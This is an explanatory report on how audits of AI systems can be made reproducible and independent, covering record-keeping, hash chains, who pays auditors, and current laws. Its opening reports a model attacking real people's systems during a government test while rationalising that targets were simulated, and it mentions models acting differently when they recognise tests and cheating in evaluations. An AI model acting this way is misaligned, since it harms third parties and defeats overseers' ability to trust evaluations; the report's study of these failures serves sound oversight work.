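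Bad behaviour in a test is worth taking seriously even if the model has written that nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's systems during a UK government test. In simulated versions of the incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

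More realistic tests are the most obvious remedy. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. But realism is hard to achieve when an agent has to use outside services, and auditors can't use real targets to test whether a model will attack them. A newer model may also detect clues that GPT-5.2 did not.

Auditors could also measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but giving little or no estimate of this effect. One way to estimate it is to run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and report both rates. But a model may suspect a test in both versions, and then the comparison would show no difference even if suspicion changes its behaviour.

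Watching the system after release avoids the problem of imitating real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that tests before release remain necessary, but recommends relying more on gradual releases, live monitoring and incident handling for control. The drawback is that people may be harmed before anyone notices a failure.

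### Does reproducibility make audits too narrow?

One objection to strict reproducibility is that it rewards auditors for asking easy questions. A multiple-choice test is much simpler to document and repeat than a week spent probing an agent in unexpected ways, which may produce one alarming transcript that nobody can recreate. Auditors who have to defend every number might stop doing open-ended work.

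The Anthropic incidents support this objection. The company's regular pre-release tests didn't reveal that its models would misbehave so severely. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether the setting was real, so repeating them more carefully wouldn't have helped. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts and came across the fourth while collecting files for METR.

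But an exploratory finding can become a repeatable test afterwards. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it on several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Williams and colleagues similarly search simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, then write fixed grading instructions for each kind and reuse them after release. Looking back, they found that this search would have revealed the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one, fairly common fault.

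Converting an audit into a repeatable test can make its results less informative about the real world. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% figure implies for the real world. Developers can also train their models to pass a test once it exists, so auditors have to keep exploring.

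An audit standard could reasonably require reproducibility for the finding but not for the search that led to it. Brundage and colleagues similarly want a standard process that leaves auditors free to choose their methods and change the scope as problems emerge. The bank and its auditor could set aside a fifth of the testing time for open-ended attacks. If one succeeds, the auditor would save the full exchange and write a test to measure how often the attack works. If the attack never works again, the report should still include it as a single observation, because one successful fraud can cost a customer their savings.

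## What must an auditor record so that another team can repeat the work?

Recording a whole audit is harder than saving the full text of one successful attack, because the auditor has to work out which details another team will need, possibly years later. The teams that tried to repeat the TikTok audits and the experiments on OpenAI's models had to guess at missing instructions, settings and model versions. Several groups have listed what auditors and developers should report, and have checked how much they report now.

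### Audit cards

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard summary to go with every audit. The summary has three principles, which apply to the whole audit, and six features, which describe how the audit came about. They drew these from 25 papers and refined them in interviews with ten experts. They then scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025, giving each report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a thorough account on each part of the card.

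| Part of the card | What the auditor should report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Principle: justification | Why the auditor chose these methods and measures | 1.10 |
| Principle: assumptions | What has to be true for the results to carry over to real use | 0.56 |
| Principle: limitations | What could make the findings wrong or narrow | 1.30 |
| Feature: who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
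| Feature: what | The system tested, the purpose, and what would make the findings obsolete | 1.25 |
| Feature: how | The test procedure and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Feature: access and resources | The kind of access, and the time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Feature: integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Feature: review | Independent checks, and a way to send corrections | 1.10 |

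The overall average was 0.86. Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access and resources. This is a serious gap, because a team that doesn't know whether the first auditors had the filters switched off can't set up the same test. None of the reports explained what change would make its findings obsolete.

Staufer and colleagues scored the 20 reports on how much they disclosed, not on how good the evaluations were. A report gets full marks for review even if nobody reviewed the work, provided it discloses this and explains why. All seven reports from outside evaluators, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, scored zero for integrity, so the low score on that criterion is not due only to the 13 reports in which developers described their own models.

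### What newer surveys found

Audit cards cover the context of an audit and leave the details of each kind of test to more specialised standards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote one such standard, STREAM, for developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders. STREAM covers how a test is reported, not the quality of the test.

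Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. All three reports missed the same seven criteria. For example, none fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or specified concrete results that would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong.

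Small details, such as which version of a test was used, can change how two models compare. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later ran their recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Because OpenAI had stated which version it used, readers can see why one comparison shows progress and the other doesn't. If it had given only the test's name, the two results would have looked contradictory.

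The largest survey is *Evaluation Cards*, in which Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the settings needed for even a basic rerun. These were the temperature and the maximum answer length, plus a few more for agents. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

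Many of these results come from leaderboards, so some of the settings may be in papers or files that the survey didn't include. But the survey was lenient, because it didn't check for random seeds or hardware.

Academic papers often don't even state when the researchers tested the model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that only 18.4% of the full papers they examined included this information. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, to deal with this and similar omissions.

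### The technical record

The government institutes' guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), has the most practical advice on what to keep. It covers only automated tests, but most of its advice also applies to red-teaming and agents.

The auditor should record the model's full name, the provider, and the system prompt, filters, tools and settings. Each answer should be saved with its date and time and any version code the provider returns. *Auditing a Moving Target*, the bias audit whose records couldn't show which model had answered, recommends that providers attach a version record to every response.

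NAAIMES recommends keeping the code's commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the program, and complete logs of what the model received and wrote. If a language model did the grading, the auditor needs its logs too. The auditor also needs individual results, not just totals. *The Moving Target* (2026), a study of how trust scores shift between generations of open models, stored only counts for each test, so nobody can use its files to compare two models question by question. The researchers have since changed their software to save individual results.

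An auditor must record excluded and failed runs, because missing answers can bias an audit. For instance, a chatbot might time out more often on the long, detailed answers that would help a fraudster. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* planned 720 calls to a model, listed all of them in a ledger, and kept 713 results, so a reader can see that seven are missing.

An auditor must record the plan and any departures from it. An auditor who tries ten ways of phrasing requests to a chatbot and reports only the mildest results can make the chatbot look safe without falsifying anything. NAAIMES therefore recommends recording which settings the evaluators tried and discarded, and why. It also recommends that they adjust their methods on one set of questions and report results from another.

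Registering the plan in advance makes later changes easier to spot. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their data, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and analysis on 25 March 2026. They then tested six models that hadn't existed on that date, so they couldn't have chosen the plan to suit the results. An auditor with a client waiting usually can't wait for new models, but can file the plan before getting access to the system. A sensible departure from the plan is acceptable if the auditor reports it and shows whether it affected the verdict.

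### A record for the 2% limit

Suppose the regulator with the 2% limit on harmful answers adopts the strict rule from earlier, under which a chatbot passes if at most 29 of 2,000 independent requests get a harmful answer. The auditor's record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and dates | The bank's chatbot, 2–4 March; the model's dated name and host; the time and any version code for each answer |
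| System prompt and filters | Full text of the prompt; fraud filter version 12, switched on |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7; at most 1,000 tokens per answer; no tools; a new conversation for each request |
| Code | Commit hash of the test program; versions of all supporting software |
| Requests | One file of 2,000, with notes on who wrote them and how; its hash, published on 1 March |
| Planned analysis | Filed on 1 March: send each request once, with up to two retries if there is no answer; count missing answers as harmful; pass at 29 or fewer |
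| Raw outputs | 1,997 complete answers and all error messages |
| Scoring | Written rules, version 3; two people grade every answer and a third settles disputes; all their grades |
| Exclusions | None |
| Failed runs | 11 requests timed out; eight got an answer on a retry and three never did |
| Result | 21 harmful answers plus three missing ones make 24, so the chatbot passes |
| Departures from the plan | A fault in the program gave two requests a third retry; both answers were harmless, and counting them as harmful would give 26, still a pass |

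The last few rows let a reader check that neither the missing answers nor the programming fault could have changed the verdict, though an auditor might be tempted to leave them out.

### What a hash trail proves

The regulator also needs to know that nobody has edited the record since March. An auditor can show this with hashes, which are codes that change whenever the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code.

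In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built this kind of record into a tool that uses language models to analyse safety hazards. For each run, the tool records the model, settings, code version, exact command and hashes of the main input files. For each model call, it logs the time, settings and hashes of the prompt and response.

An auditor can go further and link the entries into a chain. If rᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, the auditor calculates

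hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of text. Each code depends on the one before it, so altering the 40th entry changes the 40th code and every code after it. The auditor only has to publish the last one. If the regulator later recalculates the chain and gets the same final code, the entries and their order haven't changed since publication.

An intact hash chain doesn't prove that its entries are true. An auditor can hash invented answers as easily as real ones, and the hash of an answer can't show which model wrote it. A dishonest auditor could also run the test five times, keep a chain for each run and publish the most convenient one. Registering the plan first makes this harder, and the regulator could also compare the number of requests in the record with the number on the provider's bill. The date is only as reliable as the place of publication, so the auditor should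 send the hash to somebody who will keep it and has no reason to change it.

Hashes can also reveal short texts. If a hashed entry contains only the word "harmful" or "harmless", anyone can hash both words and see which hash matches. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it and keeping the string secret.

Tetteh and colleagues' tool stores only the hashes by default, to limit how much sensitive text it keeps. This is a poor default for an audit because nobody can regrade an answer from its hash, and a rerun that gives the same advice in slightly different words will have a different hash. The auditor should keep the full text somewhere secure and publish only the codes.

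### Checking the records or repeating the test

With a full record, a second team can re-analyse the stored answers or run the test again, and these support different claims.

Re-analysis can show whether the auditor counted correctly, followed the plan and graded the answers reasonably. If the regulator's graders read the same 1,997 answers and found 27 harmful ones instead of 21, adding the three missing answers would bring the total to 30, and the chatbot would fail without anyone sending it a new request. Re-analysis can also reveal problems that the first team wasn't looking for. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AI tools to search its own test transcripts, and found and fixed cases in which models had cheated.

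Checking the records usually takes far less time than a rerun, and is sometimes more informative. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) gives an invented example in which an AI agent claims that a new method scores 58.1 on a maths test, against 52.3 for the old one. The records show that the two scores come from different sets of questions, which a reviewer could notice in about three seconds. Rerunning the new method would take 40 minutes of processor time and might produce 58.1 again without revealing that the comparison was unfair.

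But re-analysis can't show that the stored answers are genuine, that they were typical of the chatbot, or that the chatbot still behaves the same way. To check those claims, somebody has to run the test again. Rerunning the same requests on the same configuration tests reproducibility. Running 2,000 new requests tests replicability, although the new count could easily differ from 21 by ten through chance alone. Rerunning the test on today's live service shows only how the service behaves today. If that result differs from the original, the second team can regrade the stored answers to help determine whether the difference comes from the graders or the chatbot.

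Often another team can only re-analyse the original data. *Auditing a Moving Target* tested four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. Only GPT-4.1 was still available, and its behaviour had changed.

### A small test to publish with the result

A position paper, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies and Require Drift-Audit Artifacts* (2026), offers a partial remedy for research. ICML is one of the main machine-learning conferences. If a paper's main claims depend on a model that a company hosts, the proposal would require the researchers to publish three things with it:

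- a few short tests of behaviour that should stay the same, such as whether the model still follows a required format, uses a tool correctly or refuses a certain request
- a machine-readable record of the model and settings
- a script that reruns the tests at a limited cost

Anyone who fails to reproduce the paper's results could start by running the script of short tests. If those fail too, the model has probably changed, and there is less reason to suspect the original researchers of a mistake. The paper predicts that this would make replications more stable and failures quicker to diagnose, but those predictions still need testing. The short tests would work better if providers published version numbers and lists of changes, which the paper also asks for.

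An auditor could attach the same kind of package to a certificate. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) similarly advises researchers who label data with models to keep a fixed set of items with known answers and rerun the model on them whenever the provider, version or settings change. For the bank's chatbot, the package should include some fraud requests, although passing 50 short tests wouldn't confirm that the rate of harmful answers is still below 2%.

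### Repeating a confidential audit

Parts of the record for the bank's chatbot shouldn't be public, because fraudsters could use the successful requests and developers could train on all 2,000. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, recommends openness by default but different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the system's owner.

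In the bank's case, the public could see the plan, the settings, the scoring rules, the counts, the hashes and a few harmless sample requests. A second auditor or the regulator would also get the full requests, the answers and the system prompt. The bank needs to see the harmful answers to fix the problem, but the auditor should then stop using the requests that produced them, because the bank could block just those requests.

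McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from it in their report. This is useful, but a body that has only read the details can't confirm the result. For that, it would need to arrange a sealed repeat, which could work as follows:

1. Before the first test, the auditor deposits the requests, code and scoring rules with the independent body and publishes their hash. The bank agrees to keep the tested configuration available for six months.
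2. The independent body picks a second auditor, who signs a confidentiality agreement and checks the deposited files against the hash.
3. The second auditor runs the test on the preserved configuration, with attestation if possible to confirm that it is the same one. The bank and the model's developer agree not to keep the requests.
4. The second auditor grades the new answers and a sample of the old ones, without seeing the original grades.
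5. The independent body publishes both counts, both verdicts and any differences in the setup. The bank can ask it to remove secrets but can't block the numbers.

This would also help with the private techniques that Brundage and colleagues would let auditors withhold, since a second team could use them without publishing them. The public would still have to trust the independent body. The second team would inherit any flaws in the original requests, so it would be wise for them to write a few hundred of their own.

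The first promise may be the hardest to keep, because the bank doesn't control the model behind its chatbot. *Auditing a Moving Target* found that providers give between zero and six months' notice before they change or retire a model, so the bank can guarantee six months only if its contract with the developer does.

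## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditors?

An independent body would pick the second auditor for the sealed repeat of the bank's audit. But the bank picked and paid the first auditor, who knows that the bank can hire somebody else next year if it doesn't like the result.

### How a client can shape an audit

A client can influence an audit without asking anyone to lie, most easily by narrowing its scope. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Outsider Oversight* that the auditors reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and didn't independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue also announced the results through its own public relations channels and made people sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report. Outsiders had very little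 information they could use to repeat the audit.

A client that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner when inspectors visited. A bank could similarly set its fraud filter to the strictest level for the week of the test. A company can also bring auditors in during development, quietly fix whatever they find and then announce a clean result. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, want auditors to report such failures even if the company fixed them before release. They point out that financial auditors report a material misrepresentation instead of letting the client quietly correct it.

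A client that controls publication can mislead people even if every auditor is honest. In the earlier example, an auditor with 500 independent prompts had an 11.5% chance of passing a chatbot that breaks the 2% limit. If the bank hires five such auditors and publishes only the most favourable report, its chance of getting a pass rises to 46%. The public wouldn't know that other auditors had failed the chatbot.

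Clients can also reward leniency with repeat business. Raji and colleagues report that car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose lenient ones. They also report that, in nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient towards companies they had inspected before. This can get worse when auditors also sell the client other services. The energy company Enron, for example, paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting before its accounting scandal.

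AI evaluators also have a reason to stay on good terms with a company because they may need access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid unwelcome findings. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses significant numbers of free tokens to run models. This suggests that changing who pays auditors wouldn't remove every kind of dependence, though it doesn't show that METR's findings are biased.

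### What other industries had to decide

Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, mainly in the United States. They divide the design of such a system into five parts:

- **Targets and scope:** whom the auditors examine and against which criteria. A national system for reporting AI incidents could direct auditors to likely problems.
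- **Independence:** who selects and pays the auditors, how long they can serve one client, and whether they can sell it other services.
- **Privileges:** the auditors' access to confidential information and their protection from retaliation. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist order to university researchers studying its advertising.
- **Professional standards:** the auditors' training, methods and qualifications, and how they can lose those qualifications.
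- **Action afterwards:** who sees the results and what the audited company has to do about them.

Every system in the survey gave auditors some access to confidential information, and all those that let clients choose and pay their auditors also had an accreditation scheme. AI companies have often hired outside auditors without either safeguard.

Several of these choices would make audits easier to repeat. Two auditors are more likely to agree on whether an advertising system breaks a particular rule in housing law than on whether it is "biased". Training also helps. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues also want a register of audit reports, with summaries available to the public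 or to approved readers. If auditors had to register each audit before it began, the bank couldn't hide its four other reports.

Rotation forces a client to change auditors. It is a weak form of repetition, because the new auditor looks at the same company afresh. One study found more corrections to financial statements in the two years after a new lead auditor took over. But the evidence on rotation is mixed, and a new auditor has to spend time learning how the company works.

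Almost none of this evidence comes from AI audits, and Raji and colleagues call their survey selective. They also warn that the parts may depend on one another. For instance, giving more access to auditors who aren't independent might achieve little.

### Who should pay?

The strongest evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, which Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Raji and colleagues report that auditors in the trial were more accurate when their pay came from a common pool instead of from the firm they were auditing. Duflo and colleagues also assigned auditors at random and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. The greater accuracy may therefore not be due to the common pool alone, but repeated measurement was part of the combination that produced it.

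Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay AI auditors. The last column is an inference from each payer's incentives, because nobody has compared these payment models for AI audits.

| Who pays | What might bias the auditor | Does it make a repeat more likely? |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The hope of more work from the same client | No; the company has little reason to buy a second opinion that might contradict a favourable one |
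| A pool funded by a levy on the industry | Pressure from whoever controls the pool | Yes, if the pool reserves money for repeats and the companies have to cooperate |
| An insurer | Lack of interest in harms that the policy doesn't cover | Sometimes, when a wrong result could be expensive for the insurer, although it may keep the results private |
| A government | Political pressure | Yes, if the government has the staff and the legal power to demand access again |

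AI evaluators get most of their money from philanthropists and frontier AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes a common fund, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Pooling the money would make each auditor less dependent on a single company. But somebody other than the companies should choose the recipients, because if the companies chose jointly, an evaluator that angered one of them might worry about losing support from all of them.

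Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But some have asked regulators about excluding AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that covers none of the damage has no reason to pay for an audit. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these models yet. They call for urgent research, and for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues propose limits on conflicts of interest. Payment shouldn't depend on the result, and an audit firm shouldn't rely heavily on one client. In other fields, the warning level is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client, but they think the AI threshold may have to be higher because there are few frontier companies. Lead auditors shouldn't directly own shares in the company they audit. People who recently worked for that company could work on a narrow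 technical question but not lead the audit.

### Public bodies or private firms?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Governments tended to do more of the auditing when the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive and the companies' claims were expensive to check. They left more to private firms when there were many products to examine and less was at stake. From this, Stein and colleagues derive three steps:

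1. Decide how critical the audit is. Letting the client choose its auditor is acceptable only if people understand the risks well and the test procedure is standardised.
2. Work out who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. A large number of audits favours private firms, provided they don't need sensitive information.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits: a public body, an expert whom a public body appoints, a firm that the client selects, or the client's own staff.

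For advanced AI, they conclude that public bodies should take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as those to national security. Private firms under public oversight could handle most audits of governance and security, as well as black-box tests. A private auditor could therefore test the bank's chatbot, while a government institute examines whether the underlying model can help with serious cyberattacks.

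The public side of this plan would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. Stein and colleagues based this rough estimate on a $25 billion American industry in 2024, so it may now be too low. They also assumed that a regime works well if it suits the conditions in its industry. They didn't measure which regimes work best, and nine cases can't confirm the assumption.

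Their division of work would make some tests easier to repeat, because a public body with a legal right of access wouldn't need the client's permission to rerun a private firm's test. It could make others harder to repeat if only one government institute can see a model's internals, because nobody outside it can check its findings. The government should therefore give a second team access too.

Critics of private auditing doubt that it can be independent enough. Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the client chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little afterwards. Manheim and colleagues say that industry-led audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built auditing system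 could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a company might use a favourable report to reassure customers even though the auditors had ignored the most serious harms. If auditors compete for clients, the lenient ones may win, as lenient car inspectors did.

Defenders of private auditing answer that governments lack the staff and speed to do all the auditing themselves. Brundage and colleagues want a large pool of for-profit and non-profit auditors, which would encourage new methods and avoid reliance on a single organisation. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessors can, where appropriate, complement developers' internal teams with independent methods and expertise. Public auditors make mistakes too. Until 2019, the US government's regular tests of face recognition didn't measure differences between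 demographic groups, a gap that outside researchers helped expose. Reputation can also restrain private auditors. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors publicly recognised for accuracy produced more accurate audits, particularly when they had conflicts of interest.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Raji and colleagues consider a fully public inspection system unlikely in the near term, and Brundage and colleagues want to move away from having clients pay their auditors. A larger private market would at least supply more teams that could repeat an audit, but those teams would still need money and access.

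### Minimum conditions for an independent evaluation

In December 2025, an association of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, and Brundage and colleagues describe its main requirements:

- **Access:** evaluators can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally they can examine its internals.
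- **Resources:** they have enough computing power to explore and refine their tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Analytic autonomy:** they decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. Their payment doesn't depend on what they find.
- **Transparency:** they disclose their identity, methods and conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, along with any limits on access or publication.

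The HireVue audit would probably have failed on both access and autonomy. The audit-card survey found a gap in what evaluators report about who chose and paid them, and the disclosure rules would also help fill it.

AEF-1 makes repeat evaluations somewhat more likely, because a second team can find out what access the first one had. But its conditions protect the team doing the evaluation, and a second team would still have to negotiate its own access. Adan and colleagues add that organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure did most of the drafting, so the standard may assume resources that other evaluators lack.

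### What accreditation and ISO certificates assure

Accreditation certifies that an auditor is competent to do a certain kind of work, but it doesn't confirm any particular audit. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and extra endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. The programme could also train academics, who have many of the right skills and might welcome the income.

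An accreditation programme would make audits easier to repeat, because more people would be qualified to do a second one. It would help more if it tested whether accredited auditors reach the same conclusion, for instance by giving every candidate the same system with a planted fault.

Raji and colleagues would rather have a professional body accredit auditors than have the government license them, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of services. Studies of accountants and dentists found that stricter licensing didn't noticeably improve their work. Accreditation still needs a real penalty. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw it from a food safety auditor who certifies a supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness.

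ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to manage AI. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those systems. If the bank has a 42001 certificate, a certifier has concluded that its management system meets the standard. The bank's certificate is more trustworthy if the certifier complies with 42006.

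Certification under either standard doesn't show that a particular chatbot gives harmful answers less than 2% of the time. The bank could follow all its procedures, keep its certificate and still have a chatbot that helps fraudsters 11% of the time. The standards make it more likely that two certifiers will examine the same parts of a management system, but they don't supply the prompts, settings and model that another team needs to repeat a test.

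Most companies still don't adopt formal AI standards, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Various unofficial industry frameworks appear faster than formal standards, and companies may choose whichever one suits them.

### A board to write the rules

Manheim and colleagues think any fixed standard for AI audits will soon be out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to handle images, so a standard written for its first version would have left out much of what the product could do by then.

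They therefore propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising the rules for how auditors work. Developers, regulators, members of the public and people harmed by AI systems would all take part. The board would promote audits of a company's safety culture and its whole process, from data collection to monitoring after release. It wouldn't decide what AI companies may do. An audit could establish whether a developer trained on copyrighted books, for example, but lawmakers would decide whether that is acceptable.

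Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may have to keep a company's secrets, but they want the confidentiality agreements to be public. Readers would then know what the auditors weren't free to say. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes a body for the EU that would set standards for evaluating general-purpose models.

A standards board would make repeat audits more likely if it required auditors to keep good records and specified what a second team could see. But if the board revised its rules often, two audits might produce different results because they followed different versions, so it would need to number and preserve every version. A board that only writes rules also can't tell whether auditors follow them.

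### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a separate organisation to check the auditors' work. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. Governments would have final approval of its standards, but it could pay more than a government agency and so compete with AI companies for staff.

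Several governments would appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, so that no one government or industry could control it. This would take time to set up. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and philanthropists to fund public reports on the quality of audits. These reports would cover whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence and whether audit reports contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

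Of the designs discussed here, this one would best support repeat audits, because the oversight body could order the ones mentioned in the first section. It would need to repeat only some audits. If it repeated one in ten, chosen at random, an auditor who skipped steps on 20 audits would have an 88% chance of having at least one repeated. But there are few frontier companies, and an auditor who skipped steps on only four audits of them would have a 34% chance, so the body should repeat a larger share of those audits.

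There is some evidence that this kind of inspection works. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which PCAOB inspections drove weaker auditors out of the market, and another in which auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it couldn't inspect. But the PCAOB doesn't publish certain faults if the audit firm fixes them within 12 months. Twelve months would be too long for AI audits, because a company may have replaced the audited model by then.

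The proposal comes partly from people who would benefit from it. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes co-founding AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing, and some of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI. This is a good reason to want outsiders on the board, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Who can run the test again?

Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over design (deciding what to test and how to score it) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the computers, data, funding and model access that a test needs). Repeating an audit requires authority over infrastructure, so an evaluator who is free to say anything can still be unable to repeat a test.

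Adan and colleagues examined 12 projects that evaluated AI in African settings. African teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure had partial independence at most. One team, for example, tested OpenAI's models using free credits from OpenAI, which the company could withdraw. Only two projects had high independence, and both controlled their own infrastructure. The link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition, since the researchers count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

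They then looked at the government institutes' three joint exercises. Eight of the ten institutes ran models at least once, and the other two, Canada's and Kenya's, have no documented run. Counting each institute separately in each exercise gives 29 records, of which 13 document a run. Seven of the other 16 come from the 2024 pilot, whose report doesn't describe what those institutes did. In the two later exercises, institutes ran models in 10 of 19 cases.

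Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the exercise on agents, but it had little control over the scoring. Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan researchers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili. The public reports don't record any right for Kenya to rerun the tests or reuse the tools.

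Canada had a similar role, so national wealth alone doesn't explain this. Either country may also have chosen to specialise in translation and analysis. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and computing power, lead at least one part of the testing, and be free to publish separately. Participants should also be able to keep using the data and tools after the exercise ends. This would make independent repetition much more likely, because an institute that doubted a result could check it without asking the lead institute to rerun the test.

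## What do current laws and agreements require of audits of advanced AI?

Illinois has passed a law requiring frontier AI developers to have independent audits every year. California and New York require only disclosure, and the federal government relies on a voluntary accord with six companies. The EU has postponed its formal assessments of high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest, though its rules for the most capable models already apply. Anthropic and OpenAI have made their own agreements with outside evaluators. As of December 2026, an outside team that doubts an audit made under one of these arrangements generally has no right to repeat it.

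### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX.) Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

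- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who also checks whether they work
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes any problems

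The external auditor's job is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is a weak criterion, because the company decides what it intends. If a company plans to check one in every thousand conversations for signs of a cyberattack and does so, the auditor can report that the monitoring operates as intended, even if that is far too few. A second auditor would probably agree, so the audit would be easy to reproduce but would reveal little about whether the model is safe.

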